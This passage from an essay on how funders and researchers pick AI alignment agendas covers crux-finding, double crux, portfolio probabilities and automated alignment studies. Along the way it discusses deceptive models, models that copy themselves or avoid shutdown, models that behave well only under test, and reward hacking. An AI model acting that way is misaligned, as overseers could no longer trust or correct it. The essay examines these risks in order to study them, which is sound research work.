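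Zarncke warned that an empty cell might mean that people have neglected a problem, that the problem no longer matters, or that he made a mistake. His own agenda had something in nearly every column because, he explained, he knew his work best and could link it easily. He noted that the logical order of the propositions might not be the order in which people should work on them.

### One difficulty, many plans

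A comparison can also ask a single question of every agenda. In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI asked whether each of several alignment plans dealt with one difficulty, which he called the sharp left turn. He expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would begin to extend far beyond what it was trained on, but its good behaviour would not. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have offspring, but once they could accumulate knowledge through culture, they became far more capable and invented birth control.

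Soares asked whether a plan would help with the sharp left turn if it succeeded on its own terms, and kept that apart from whether it would succeed. Some of his verdicts were:

- Training AI systems to be truthful doesn't help, because nobody knows how to make truthfulness, or any other goal, last through the change.
- ARC's earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge would train a second system to report what the first one knows. Either the reporter gets left behind when the first system takes off, or it keeps up and becomes just as hard to trust.
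- Dividing AI into many narrow services is an attempt to avoid the difficulty, and he expected somebody else to build a more dangerous system first.
- Interpretability would help if its tools still worked on the transformed system, if that system's design allowed people to aim it at a goal, and if the tools gave people enough understanding to do so. He doubted all three but wanted more of the research.
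- Natural abstractions would solve a large part of the problem, though he did not believe its main hypothesis.

His complaint was that very few people were working on the difficulty at all. He didn't claim that it was unusually hard.

Soares wrote most of the comparison as imaginary conversations with the researchers, and he admitted that he had shown only a few of these to the people concerned because checking them was taking too long. Several of them corrected him. Wentworth wrote that he had never spent much time on the project Soares described as his main one. One of the researchers behind eliciting latent knowledge replied that they did not expect to be able to ask an AI system whether it was being deceptive, since it might not know. A researcher behind the work on truthfulness had never thought of it as a plan for solving the central problems. A funder who fills in cells for other people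 will make similar mistakes, and it takes little effort to send each researcher their own row to check.

The claim that "an AI system's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment" would be another column in the table above, and Soares in effect wrote "needs false" in most of its cells. Rohin Shah accepted that description of the plans he considered. He didn't expect this "sharp left turn", so he worked on alignment in the situations he did expect, and he cared a lot about finding out whether he or Soares was right. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose views Soares had imagined, put the probability of Soares's view at perhaps 20%. Someone who agrees with Ngo can think Soares is probably wrong and still worry that so many plans depend on his being wrong.

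Paul Christiano, who was running ARC, disagreed about method. He thought researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can state concretely and try to make progress on those, while accepting that they can't foresee every problem. He also thought they shouldn't become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see fairly specifically where it gets stuck, and he did not yet see this for the sharp left turn.

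Wentworth objected that this assumes that stating the problem isn't the hard part of alignment. If it is, people who work only on the clear parts will never reach it. Christiano answered that he called a difficulty "concrete" if somebody can give examples of it, explain how it causes particular approaches to fail, say where it would appear when the problem is broken into parts, and change their mind if it doesn't appear there. It doesn't have to be formal. Wentworth said he basically accepted this. Another commenter added that researchers who follow Wentworth's original advice could spend any amount of time trying to pin down a difficulty that doesn't exist.

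Christiano's standard is a good way to decide which cruxes get a column. Soares partly meets it, because his account of the reporter that gets left behind describes a specific approach failing at a specific step. It is less clear what evidence he would have accepted against the sharp left turn, since he expected little further warning before it happened. A funder could reasonably give the sharp left turn a column and fund a little work to make it more concrete, without basing her other grants on it.

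### What shared cruxes mean for a funder

A single researcher can work on only one or two agendas, so she mostly cares which is best. A funder can support several, and the best combination isn't always the agendas that look best individually. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) recommends pursuing agendas with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning ones that don't all fail for the same reason.

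Suppose a funder is choosing two agendas to fund from several. Each agenda succeeds with probability 0.4 if its crux is true and can't succeed otherwise. Each crux has a 0.5 probability of being true, so each agenda has a 0.2 chance of success. Suppose also that once the cruxes are settled, one agenda's success doesn't affect the other's.

If both agendas depend on the same crux, there is a 0.5 chance that neither can work. If the crux is true, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.64. The overall chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32.

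If the cruxes are independent, each agenda fails with probability 0.8. Both fail with probability 0.64, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.36.

If the cruxes are opposites, exactly one agenda can work. That agenda has a 0.4 probability of success, so the overall probability of success is also 0.4.

| Relation between the cruxes | At least one succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Same crux | 0.32 | 0.08 |
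| Independent cruxes | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Opposite cruxes | 0.40 | 0 |

The average number of successes is 0.4 in all three cases. Opposite cruxes do better only because the two agendas never both succeed, and a second success might add little. If the funder needs both agendas to succeed, for example because one supplies a tool the other requires, the ranking reverses and she should want them to share a crux.

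She can also use this to work out how much weaker a second agenda could be and still deserve the money. Suppose she already funds one agenda, and the obvious second choice shares its crux and would succeed with probability 0.4 if the crux were true. An agenda with an independent crux would be just as good a second choice with a conditional probability of 0.3, and one with the opposite crux would need only 0.24. So if she already supports reverse engineering, high-actuation spaces could be worth a grant even if she gives it a considerably lower conditional probability of success than heuristic explanations.

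Funding agendas on opposite sides of a crux stops being the better choice when a funder is fairly sure the crux is true. If she gives it a probability of 0.9, two agendas that both need it to be true have a 0.58 chance of at least one success, while an opposed pair has a 0.40 chance. The chances are equal at a probability of 0.625. Above that, she should put both grants on the side she believes in, unless the agenda on the other side is much better.

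Spreading funding matters more as the number of agendas grows. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas like natural abstractions, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even though he didn't expect that one to work. Suppose each of a hundred agendas has a 1% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If they all depend on one crux that has a 10% chance of being true, and each independently has a 10% chance of success when it is, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%. Adding a thousand more agendas with the same crux would barely raise it.

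Agendas that share no cruxes can still fail together if they rely on the same few senior people or on access to one company's models. Kidd argued that the main shortage was of research leads, who can take responsibility for a threat model and a route to impact, and that engineers and other contributors were much easier to find or train. If so, a funder may find nobody to lead the agenda that would best balance her grants, and it may be most useful to fund training for someone who could.

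A funder can sometimes wait until a crux is settled before choosing agendas. Suppose she can fund two agendas, and each side of the crux has two, each with a 0.4 chance of success if the crux is resolved in its favor. Without knowing the answer, her best pair gives a 0.40 chance of at least one success. If she could settle the crux first, she would fund the two agendas on the right side, raising the chance to 0.64.

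## Finding the crux between two researchers who disagree

Settling a crux before choosing between agendas only helps if the people choosing agree on what the crux is. Two colleagues may have lists of cruxes with nothing in common. Double crux is a way to look for a proposition that would change one colleague's mind if it were true and the other's if it were false.

### The procedure

Suppose Maya and Tom run a small alignment team and can hire one more person. Maya wants someone to work on mechanistic interpretability, and Tom wants someone to work on debate.

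Two researchers who disagree should first check that the conversation is worth having. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* repeats four preconditions from Sabien's original post. Each person has to accept that they might be the one who is wrong, trust that the other's beliefs make sense given what the other has seen, think that the question has a true answer, and want to know it. If one of them has already committed to a decision that the discussion was meant to inform, they can skip the rest of the process.

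Next they state the disagreement as a choice, such as whether to hire for debate this year, because a claim like "interpretability is overrated" gives them nothing to decide. Sabien advises people to define their terms at this point, because some disagreements then disappear. For example, Tom may object only to explaining whole networks, while Maya wants someone to build simple deception detectors. If so, they may be able to agree on a hire straight away.

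If they still disagree, each writes a list of cruxes alone. They should look for beliefs that would change their own choice, and leave out arguments that they merely hope will work on the other person. Maya writes:

- Interpretability tools will catch deception in models much larger than today's.
- A deceptive model could learn to win debates in front of human judges.

Tom writes:

- Explaining a large model will cost more than developers are willing to pay.
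- With help from debaters, people can judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

Maya and Tom then compare lists. Their first items nearly contradict each other, so they can combine them into one proposition: "Within two years, an interpretability tool will catch deception in the largest available model, at a cost developers would pay." Maya would hire for debate if she came to think this was false, and Tom would hire for interpretability if he came to think it was true. Sabien counts finding such a proposition as progress even before anyone knows whether it is true, because the two now agree on what their choice depends on.

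They can easily be wrong about what would change their minds, so CFAR's version includes a step called "resonate", in which both people imagine each answer and check whether their choice changes. If Maya imagines 2028 without such a tool and still favors interpretability, she has named the wrong crux.

The proposition also has to be observable. Maya and Tom might agree to count only deception that someone deliberately trained into a model, and to require the tool to catch at least half of it. If they can't agree on an observation, they treat the crux as a new disagreement and start again. For example, Tom might expect high costs because he thinks networks get harder to explain as they grow, which they could check on existing models.

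Maya and Tom can still use the method if only Maya can find clear cruxes, by working on hers. A third colleague can listen for places where they are talking past each other. If Tom has never heard of double crux, Maya can still tell him what would change her mind and ask what he sees that she doesn't.

### Lewis's objection

In "Contra double crux", published on LessWrong in October 2017, Gregory Lewis argued that when reasonable people disagree about a difficult subject, their beliefs usually rest on many reasons, none of them decisive. If someone showed him that the existence of evil was no argument against God, he would still be fairly sceptical that God exists, and a believer who came to accept the argument from evil might keep her faith for other reasons. He concluded that a single crux is rare, and that it is much rarer for two people to share one.

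In one of Lewis's examples, about alignment research, he and Carl Shulman had bet money on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but he thought Shulman could lose and still have a good opinion of MIRI because of other evidence. So the result of the bet was a crux for Lewis but possibly not for Shulman.

Lewis also worried that double crux teaches bad habits. In his experience, good thinkers mostly agree about which considerations are relevant and which side each one supports, but disagree about how much weight to give them. He thought double crux encourages people to be pleased when they find that a controversial belief of theirs depends on one consideration. They should instead suspect that they have given it too much weight, and ask other people who know the subject.

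He proposed a test of whether people who say they have found a crux really have. He argued that if giving up the crux C would make someone give up belief B, they can't consistently be more confident of B than of C. He offered to bet that people trained in the method would break this rule more than a quarter of the time.

Lewis's rule is too strict. Suppose Maya gives C a probability of 0.6, and would be certain of B if C were true and give B a 0.4 chance if C were false. Her probability for B is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, which is higher than her probability for C. But learning that C was false would still change her mind in the ordinary sense, from thinking B likely to thinking it unlikely. The rule holds only when B is impossible without C. It also doesn't apply to choices, because a researcher can reasonably choose an agenda that she expects to fail.

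Lewis's alternative came from watching very good philosophers argue. Each side names the considerations that most affect its confidence. They discuss these in order of how much progress they expect to make on each, and move on when the next one looks more promising. They don't need to share a crux. They also stop to read what experts have written, which Lewis thought was surprisingly often a better use of the time than talking.

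### The developers' replies

Sabien replied that CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people at workshops, and that they had been surprised by how often they found double cruxes. He thought Lewis's alternative was about 85% the same as double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. Sabien also thought it was unfair to compare an afternoon's training with the skill of professional philosophers. He said his support would drop drastically if, for example, at least half the people who had reported good experiences later decided that the benefit hadn't lasted.

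Eli Tyre, who had done the most recent work on the method, gave a better answer to the argument that people have many reasons for their beliefs. A person has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but all of them would become irrelevant if he learned he was on the Moon. Tyre thought many stubborn disagreements have this structure, and that people miss it because each side takes its own background assumption for granted. In one conversation about open borders, one person turned out to expect almost no increase in immigration. The two settled that question with published statistics and a rough estimate.

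Tyre's argument applies to the many alignment agendas that work only if today's AI design lasts, because a new design could make all their supporting experiments irrelevant at once.

Tyre conceded that double crux is hard to use successfully. He had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff who knew it very well. He wasn't convinced it was the best framework, and more often used a one-sided method of trying to understand the other person's view. He thought most of the value came from separate habits, such as asking what would change one's mind, and from having the word "crux". Sabien conceded that CFAR's published material wasn't enough by itself to teach the method.

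Lewis noticed that the developers disagreed about how many cruxes a belief usually has. Sabien thought people often had one, while a colleague at CFAR thought a typical belief had many. This determines whether Maya and Tom should stop looking after they find the first crux.

Tyre thought the method worked best for two people with similar goals who disagree about what to do, which describes Maya and Tom fairly well. They also have only two options, so each only needs to find what would change their choice. Still, Lewis is probably right about many agenda choices, since these can depend on timelines, threat models, personal fit and what everyone else is doing. A sensible compromise is to spend an hour looking for a shared crux, then switch to Lewis's ranked list if none turns up.

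### Evidence that it works

In its classes, CFAR paired people off for about 20 minutes and then gave them a short questionnaire. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. On average, participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10. The average was 8.08 among those who had found a double crux and 7.56 among those who hadn't.

This is weak evidence. CFAR had no comparison group that simply talked for 20 minutes, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have been more willing to say they had found something. Lewis argued that even CFAR's instructors should give such reports very little weight, since practitioners of useless medical treatments also see many satisfied customers.

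Accounts from people outside the workshops are mixed. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, local practice groups often had trouble finding anything to disagree about, and strangers online didn't trust each other enough. One commenter had twice tried to discuss a practical question and ended up arguing about how to add up different people's welfare, even though both sides were utilitarians. Others replied that finding such a deep disagreement was a success. Finding one would at least save Maya and Tom from arguing about experiments that couldn't change either of their minds, but they would still have to decide how to fill the job.

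Public examples were also hard to find. The usual example was a conversation involving Sarah Constantin, and Lewis struggled to find a double crux in her written account. People have reasons to keep these conversations private, since critics can use a public change of mind against them.

Scientists have a related practice called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design a study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed people who had tried it. About 34% reported that someone on either side had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that no one had, and the researchers classified another 41% of the answers as "complicated". Some people in this last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which would be useful to two alignment researchers even if neither abandoned their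 agenda.

### Karnofsky and Soares on AI that does alignment research

A published exchange between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Nate Soares of MIRI shows how much work it can take to find a crux. It began in late 2022, when Soares commented on a draft by Karnofsky (he later published the comments as *Truth and Advantage*), and the two then argued over Slack. Karnofsky summarised the result in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the whole summary. They probably spent longer on the summary than on the argument.

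The two researchers disagreed about whether developers could train an AI system to do important new alignment research without making it dangerous. They both used "dangerous" to mean that the system would be powerful, would pursue things that help with almost any goal (such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off), and would not reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon.

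To make the disagreement specific, Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training method that he considered fairly safe. Developers would build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it was capable of top-level alignment research. They would then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good behaviour, to make it act exactly like a particular researcher, whom Karnofsky's summary calls Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

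Soares expected an imperfect model of Alice to be dangerous. To predict what Alice does at the edge of human knowledge, the model would need general habits such as rethinking its aims, keeping its options open and removing obstacles. Human writing is full of examples of these habits, so the model would learn them well. It would have much less opportunity to learn Alice's decency. Even a model that represented Alice as secretly wanting to turn the world into paperclips would predict that she doesn't murder strangers for money, since murder would be a bad way to get paperclips. So the model would either become dangerous before it became trustworthy or never produce anything new.

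Karnofsky found two possible cruxes. The first was whether a realistic amount of training could teach a model to avoid terrible actions reliably. The second was whether important alignment research requires as much reflection and ambition as Soares thought. Karnofsky could imagine a system that did excellent research while being "dumb in many ways". He thought the second crux might be more important, because if Soares was right about it, the research would lead the model into situations so strange that its good behaviour would be much less likely to last.

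The disagreement matters for deciding what research to do and whether to rely on AI systems to do alignment research. If the imaginary method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that many methods that are more realistic might also work. Developers might get lucky, and extra precautions could improve their chances. If it had at most a 10% chance, he would think developers would need a big advance in interpretability, in systems of checks and balances, or in training methods. Soares agreed that if he was right, nobody had a clear way to fix the problem, and that competition between developers would make it worse.

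The second belief comes close to a double crux, but only for this training method. Soares's argument fails if the research doesn't require those habits. He would still be pessimistic in general, because he thought this was only one of many separate ways for AI to end in disaster. Even if Karnofsky had persuaded him on this point, Soares might still have chosen the same research.

They also tried to agree on what future evidence should change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his if AI systors did really useful alignment research while their training still resembled that of 2023 and they still seemed silly in important ways, with little sign of reflecting on their goals. He would count the research as really useful if an AI system contributed more than anyone else to a paper about as good as the weaker ones on a list he gave, which included John Wentworth's telephone theorem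 and ARC's work on heuristic arguments. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were fairly often the lead authors of papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced no really useful alignment research.

Soares was less hopeful about a clear signal, since people had often been excited by alignment work that he considered hopeless. Karnofsky accepted that they might look at the same paper and both feel vindicated. They could have reduced this risk by choosing a judge in advance, or by each grading some existing papers to see how much their standards differed. Karnofsky had no test for the other crux, because the failures Soares feared would appear only in situations unlike anything in training.

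Part of the disagreement was about whose judgment to trust. Soares said his confidence, about 85%, came from repeatedly imagining how such training would go. Karnofsky doubted that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed, and gave some weight to machine learning researchers who had rejected the idea. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested an underlying difference about how research advances. The commenter said Soares thinks it advances mainly when people notice that their ideas are wrong and drop them, while the commenter thought the slow part was finding ideas that are right. Karnofsky and Soares could study this question without waiting for any AI system, because it is about how people do research.

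A later reviewer of the exchange questioned why a small amount of reinforcement learning should be enough, noting that the success of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made such training look much more important. Karnofsky chose his hypothetical method partly because it avoided pushing a model hard towards results. If a model needs a lot of reinforcement learning before it can do good alignment research, its success would be weaker evidence against Soares's view than Karnofsky hoped, because its training would no longer resemble that of 2023. The reviewer thought neither side had a decisive argument, but worried that any imitation of Alice might be either too good to be safe or too bad to be useful.

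### Measuring how far an answer would bring two people together

FRI, which ran the Conditional Trees study, compares possible cruxes between two people by "value of discrimination", or how much the two should expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. FRI has a separate measure, "value of information", for one person's belief.

Let U be the question they ultimately disagree about, and let c be the possible crux. Maya and Tom currently give U the probabilities m and t. If c turned out true, these would become m₁ and t₁, and if c turned out false, m₀ and t₀. With q as the probability of c, a simple formula for the value of discrimination is:

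VOD = |m − t| − [q|m₁ − t₁| + (1 − q)|m₀ − t₀|]

The first term is the gap between Maya and Tom now, and the part in square brackets is the gap they should expect after the answer. They may disagree about q, so the examples below use the average of their two estimates. The answer should bring them closer together if the score is positive and drive them further apart if it is negative. FRI calls a question with a positive score a convergent crux.

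Suppose U is that interpretability tools will catch deception in the first very dangerous AI systems. Maya gives this a probability of 0.60 and Tom gives it 0.20. They consider two questions:

| Possible crux | P(yes): Maya, Tom | P(U) after yes: Maya, Tom | P(U) after no: Maya, Tom | Expected gap | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a tool catch planted deception in the largest model within two years? | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
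| Will leading AI systems keep today's basic design until 2030? | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

The test on planted deception would remove three quarters of their disagreement, whatever the result. Both researchers would also learn a lot from the answer to the question about design, but their views would move in the same direction and, on average, stay as far apart as they are now.

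If two people give c the same probability, this formula can never produce a positive score, whatever the other numbers are. Each person's current belief is the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, so the gap between them can't be expected to shrink. To find a question that should bring their beliefs closer, Maya and Tom need one whose answer they predict differently and that would shift both their beliefs. People using double crux look for the same kind of question.

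A question that scores zero can still help in choosing an agenda. Suppose Maya and Tom both think the team should hire for interpretability if the probability of U is above one third. They currently disagree about whom to hire. If today's design lasts, Maya's probability would be 0.85 and Tom's 0.35, so they would both choose interpretability even though the gap between their probabilities had grown.

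### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

FRI tried something similar on a larger scale in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by the wider effective altruism community.

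The sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. FRI asked them to look for questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to the second change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the increased attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later reported the study in *Risk Analysis*.

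Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The two groups also largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

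One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

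The formula makes the small effect less surprising. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. If two people expect much the same things to happen by 2030, few questions resolved by then can be expected to bring their views closer. FRI made the related point that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

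The wording of the questions also caused difficulty. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found several questions confusing and thought that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware. Two people could accept a confusing question as their crux and later disagree about its answer.

The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's were mainly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mainly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Investigating one group's questions would often have done little to persuade the other. Both groups did consider it very informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising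 new evidence, but they could also simply be deferring to their peers.

These results support Lewis more than they support the developers of double crux, though the test was hard. FRI deliberately chose people whose views were very far apart, and mostly considered evidence that would arrive within seven years about an outcome that could be decades away. Maya and Tom start much closer together and can pick a question about their own work.

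### From levels of risk to the choice of an agenda

The FRI study was about how likely a catastrophe is, so we can only infer what it implies for choosing agendas. *Why They Disagree* is also about AI risk, and sorts disagreements on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Its categories might still help Maya and Tom notice that they are arguing about a definition.

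People can disagree about the level of risk and still make the same choice. One of FRI's sceptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The level of risk, which the study examined for eight weeks, was therefore not a crux for that person's views on policy.

To test double crux directly, experimenters could ask pairs of researchers which agenda they would work on or fund, then assign some pairs to use double crux and others to talk without it for the same amount of time. They would record whether the researchers' choices changed, and ask again a year later to see whether any changes lasted. A research organisation could run a small version when it next decides whom to hire.

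Researchers who can't find a shared crux will probably need two investigations. For example, Maya might change her mind after a test of interpretability tools on a larger model, and Tom only after seeing how often human judges get debates wrong. If they run only the interpretability test, the result may change Maya's choice but not Tom's.

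## Turning a crux into a test

Maya can learn from a test of interpretability tools only if the result could count against her view. She and Tom might agree that their choice depends on whether a tool can catch deception in the largest available model, but still disagree about what an experiment showed. To avoid this, they have to do most of their arguing about how to interpret the results before the experiment starts.

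### From a belief to an observation

Maya and Tom begin by naming a result that one of them expects and the other doesn't. Suppose a colleague trains deception into 20 copies of a model and leaves another 20 alone, and the tool has to pick out the deceptive ones. Maya gives an 80% chance that it will flag at least ten of the deceptive copies, and Tom gives 20%. A demonstration on a single copy would be a poor test, because Tom also expects the tool to succeed occasionally.

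Next, Maya and Tom set the passing score. A tool that raised an alarm about every model would flag all 20 deceptive copies, so they allow at most two false alarms among the untouched ones. They also set a maximum cost, since their crux was about a price developers would pay. Without these conditions, a tool could pass even if the belief were false. A sceptical colleague can help by describing the easiest way for a tool to pass.

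If Maya and Tom set the passing score after seeing the result, each would be tempted to choose one that suited them. A tool that caught eight copies would look promising to Maya and hopeless to Tom. They should also agree on how many attempts count, because anyone who can rerun a noisy test will eventually pass it.

Then they write down what they would do after each result. If the tool passes, they hire for interpretability, and if it catches fewer than ten copies, they hire for debate. They also need a plan for awkward results, such as the tool catching 15 copies at three times the maximum cost. If they would hire the same person whatever the result, they can cancel the test.

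Each should also say how they would explain away a result they didn't like. Maya might blame a failure on the tool's settings, so Tom could let her tune it on other models first. Tom might dismiss a success by saying that planted deception is easier to find than deception that arises by itself. If he really believes this, they need a harder test or have to accept that this one can change only Maya's mind.

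It usually makes sense to try the smallest informative test first. Maya could spend a week trying the tool on a few copies of a small model, and if it failed there, it probably wouldn't work on the largest one. But a pilot can be too weak to be worth running. Suppose she gives the tool a 50% chance of working, and her pilot would fail a working tool half the time and pass a useless one 10% of the time. After a failed pilot, she should still give the tool about a 36% chance of working, so she shouldn't treat the question as settled.

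### Systems that do not exist yet

When a crux is about future systems, researchers should separately estimate the probability that findings on present models will carry over to them. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that her method works on present models, and thinks that if it does, it has a 50% chance of working on the first very dangerous ones. The probability that it works on both is then 47.5%. Proving that it works on present models would raise this only to 50%, so she would do better to investigate whether results like hers carry over.

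She can partly do this with existing models, by developing a method on small models and trying it on a larger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment where this went badly. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to let a weak model teach a stronger one which of two chat responses is better. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant the student reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

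The agents had worked on models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Anthropic tried only one simple way of evaluating the method, so it may work better than this result suggests. Still, anyone who had thought it very likely that what worked on the small models would work on the big one should have lowered that probability.

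A trial like this gives evidence only about the differences between models that it includes. Claude Sonnet 4 was larger than the earlier models and trained differently, but nobody had reason to think it was trying to defeat the method. A researcher who worries that a future system will recognise tests and behave well during them needs a current model trained to do that. She can also publish a prediction about the next generation of models before it comes out. An argument whose predictions were correct for several generations deserves more trust about the next one, though less if the next one has a new design.

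### Proofs and counterexamples

For a theoretical crux, the observation is usually a proof or a counterexample, and the two are rarely equally likely. A single strange circuit could quickly refute ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, but Neyman doubts that anyone could ever prove it.

The easiest test to run is often a computer search through small cases. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it had a good chance of finding a counterexample if the conjecture was false, and the researcher should estimate that chance beforehand. Suppose she gives a conjecture a 60% chance of being true. If a month's search would find a counterexample 50% of the time when the conjecture is false, an empty search should raise her probability to 75%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, an empty search should raise her probability to about 61%.

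She also has to decide which counterexamples matter. If she could answer every one by adjusting the conjecture slightly, no result could count against her. She could allow herself a single repair and state now what it must preserve for the agenda to still serve its purpose. She also needs a standard for accepting a proof. Wentworth and Lorell's first proof had a faulty step, so she might require that two people with no stake in the agenda check every step.

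### Beliefs that expire

Some cruxes are true when a researcher writes them down but are no longer true a year later. For example, some safety plans rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so they depend partly on models being unable to do difficult tasks without writing anything down.

One forecast, based on data up to April 2026, measured what models can do without written reasoning by the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The median prediction was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This weakens the belief that models can do little without written reasoning. The estimate is rough because the model gets nearly all the tasks right, which also makes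 the test less useful.

Claims that AI systems can't do something are especially likely to become outdated. An author should state which model was tested and when, and plan to repeat the test when a clearly stronger model appears instead of waiting for an annual review. This is easier if the test takes little time and money to run and the author has set aside some harder tasks.

### Whether AI systems can do alignment research

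One such crux, which affects almost everyone in the field, is whether AI systems can do alignment research well enough that people should spend more of their time directing and checking it and less doing it themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at this research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. A researcher choosing what to do next year needs to know how much of the work AI systems can do now.

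"Alignment research" is too broad a category to test. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular AI system more aligned. An AI system could be excellent at one of these and poor at another. Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions partly because they gave AI systems different kinds of work.

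### Ten failures that people could already measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten ways in which models misbehave: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. All ten already had public benchmarks, so software could score an attempted fix without a person judging it.

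For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it. The system froze the paper before training began so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the result. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

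Each method's score was how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance it closed. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in automated audits where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

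Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. These researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

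Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. A fairer test would let the researchers revise their ideas too, and rescore each group's top-scoring idea on fresh questions.

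Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. For problems like these, suggesting a training method doesn't seem to be a good use of an experienced researcher's time, especially when an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers earned $150.

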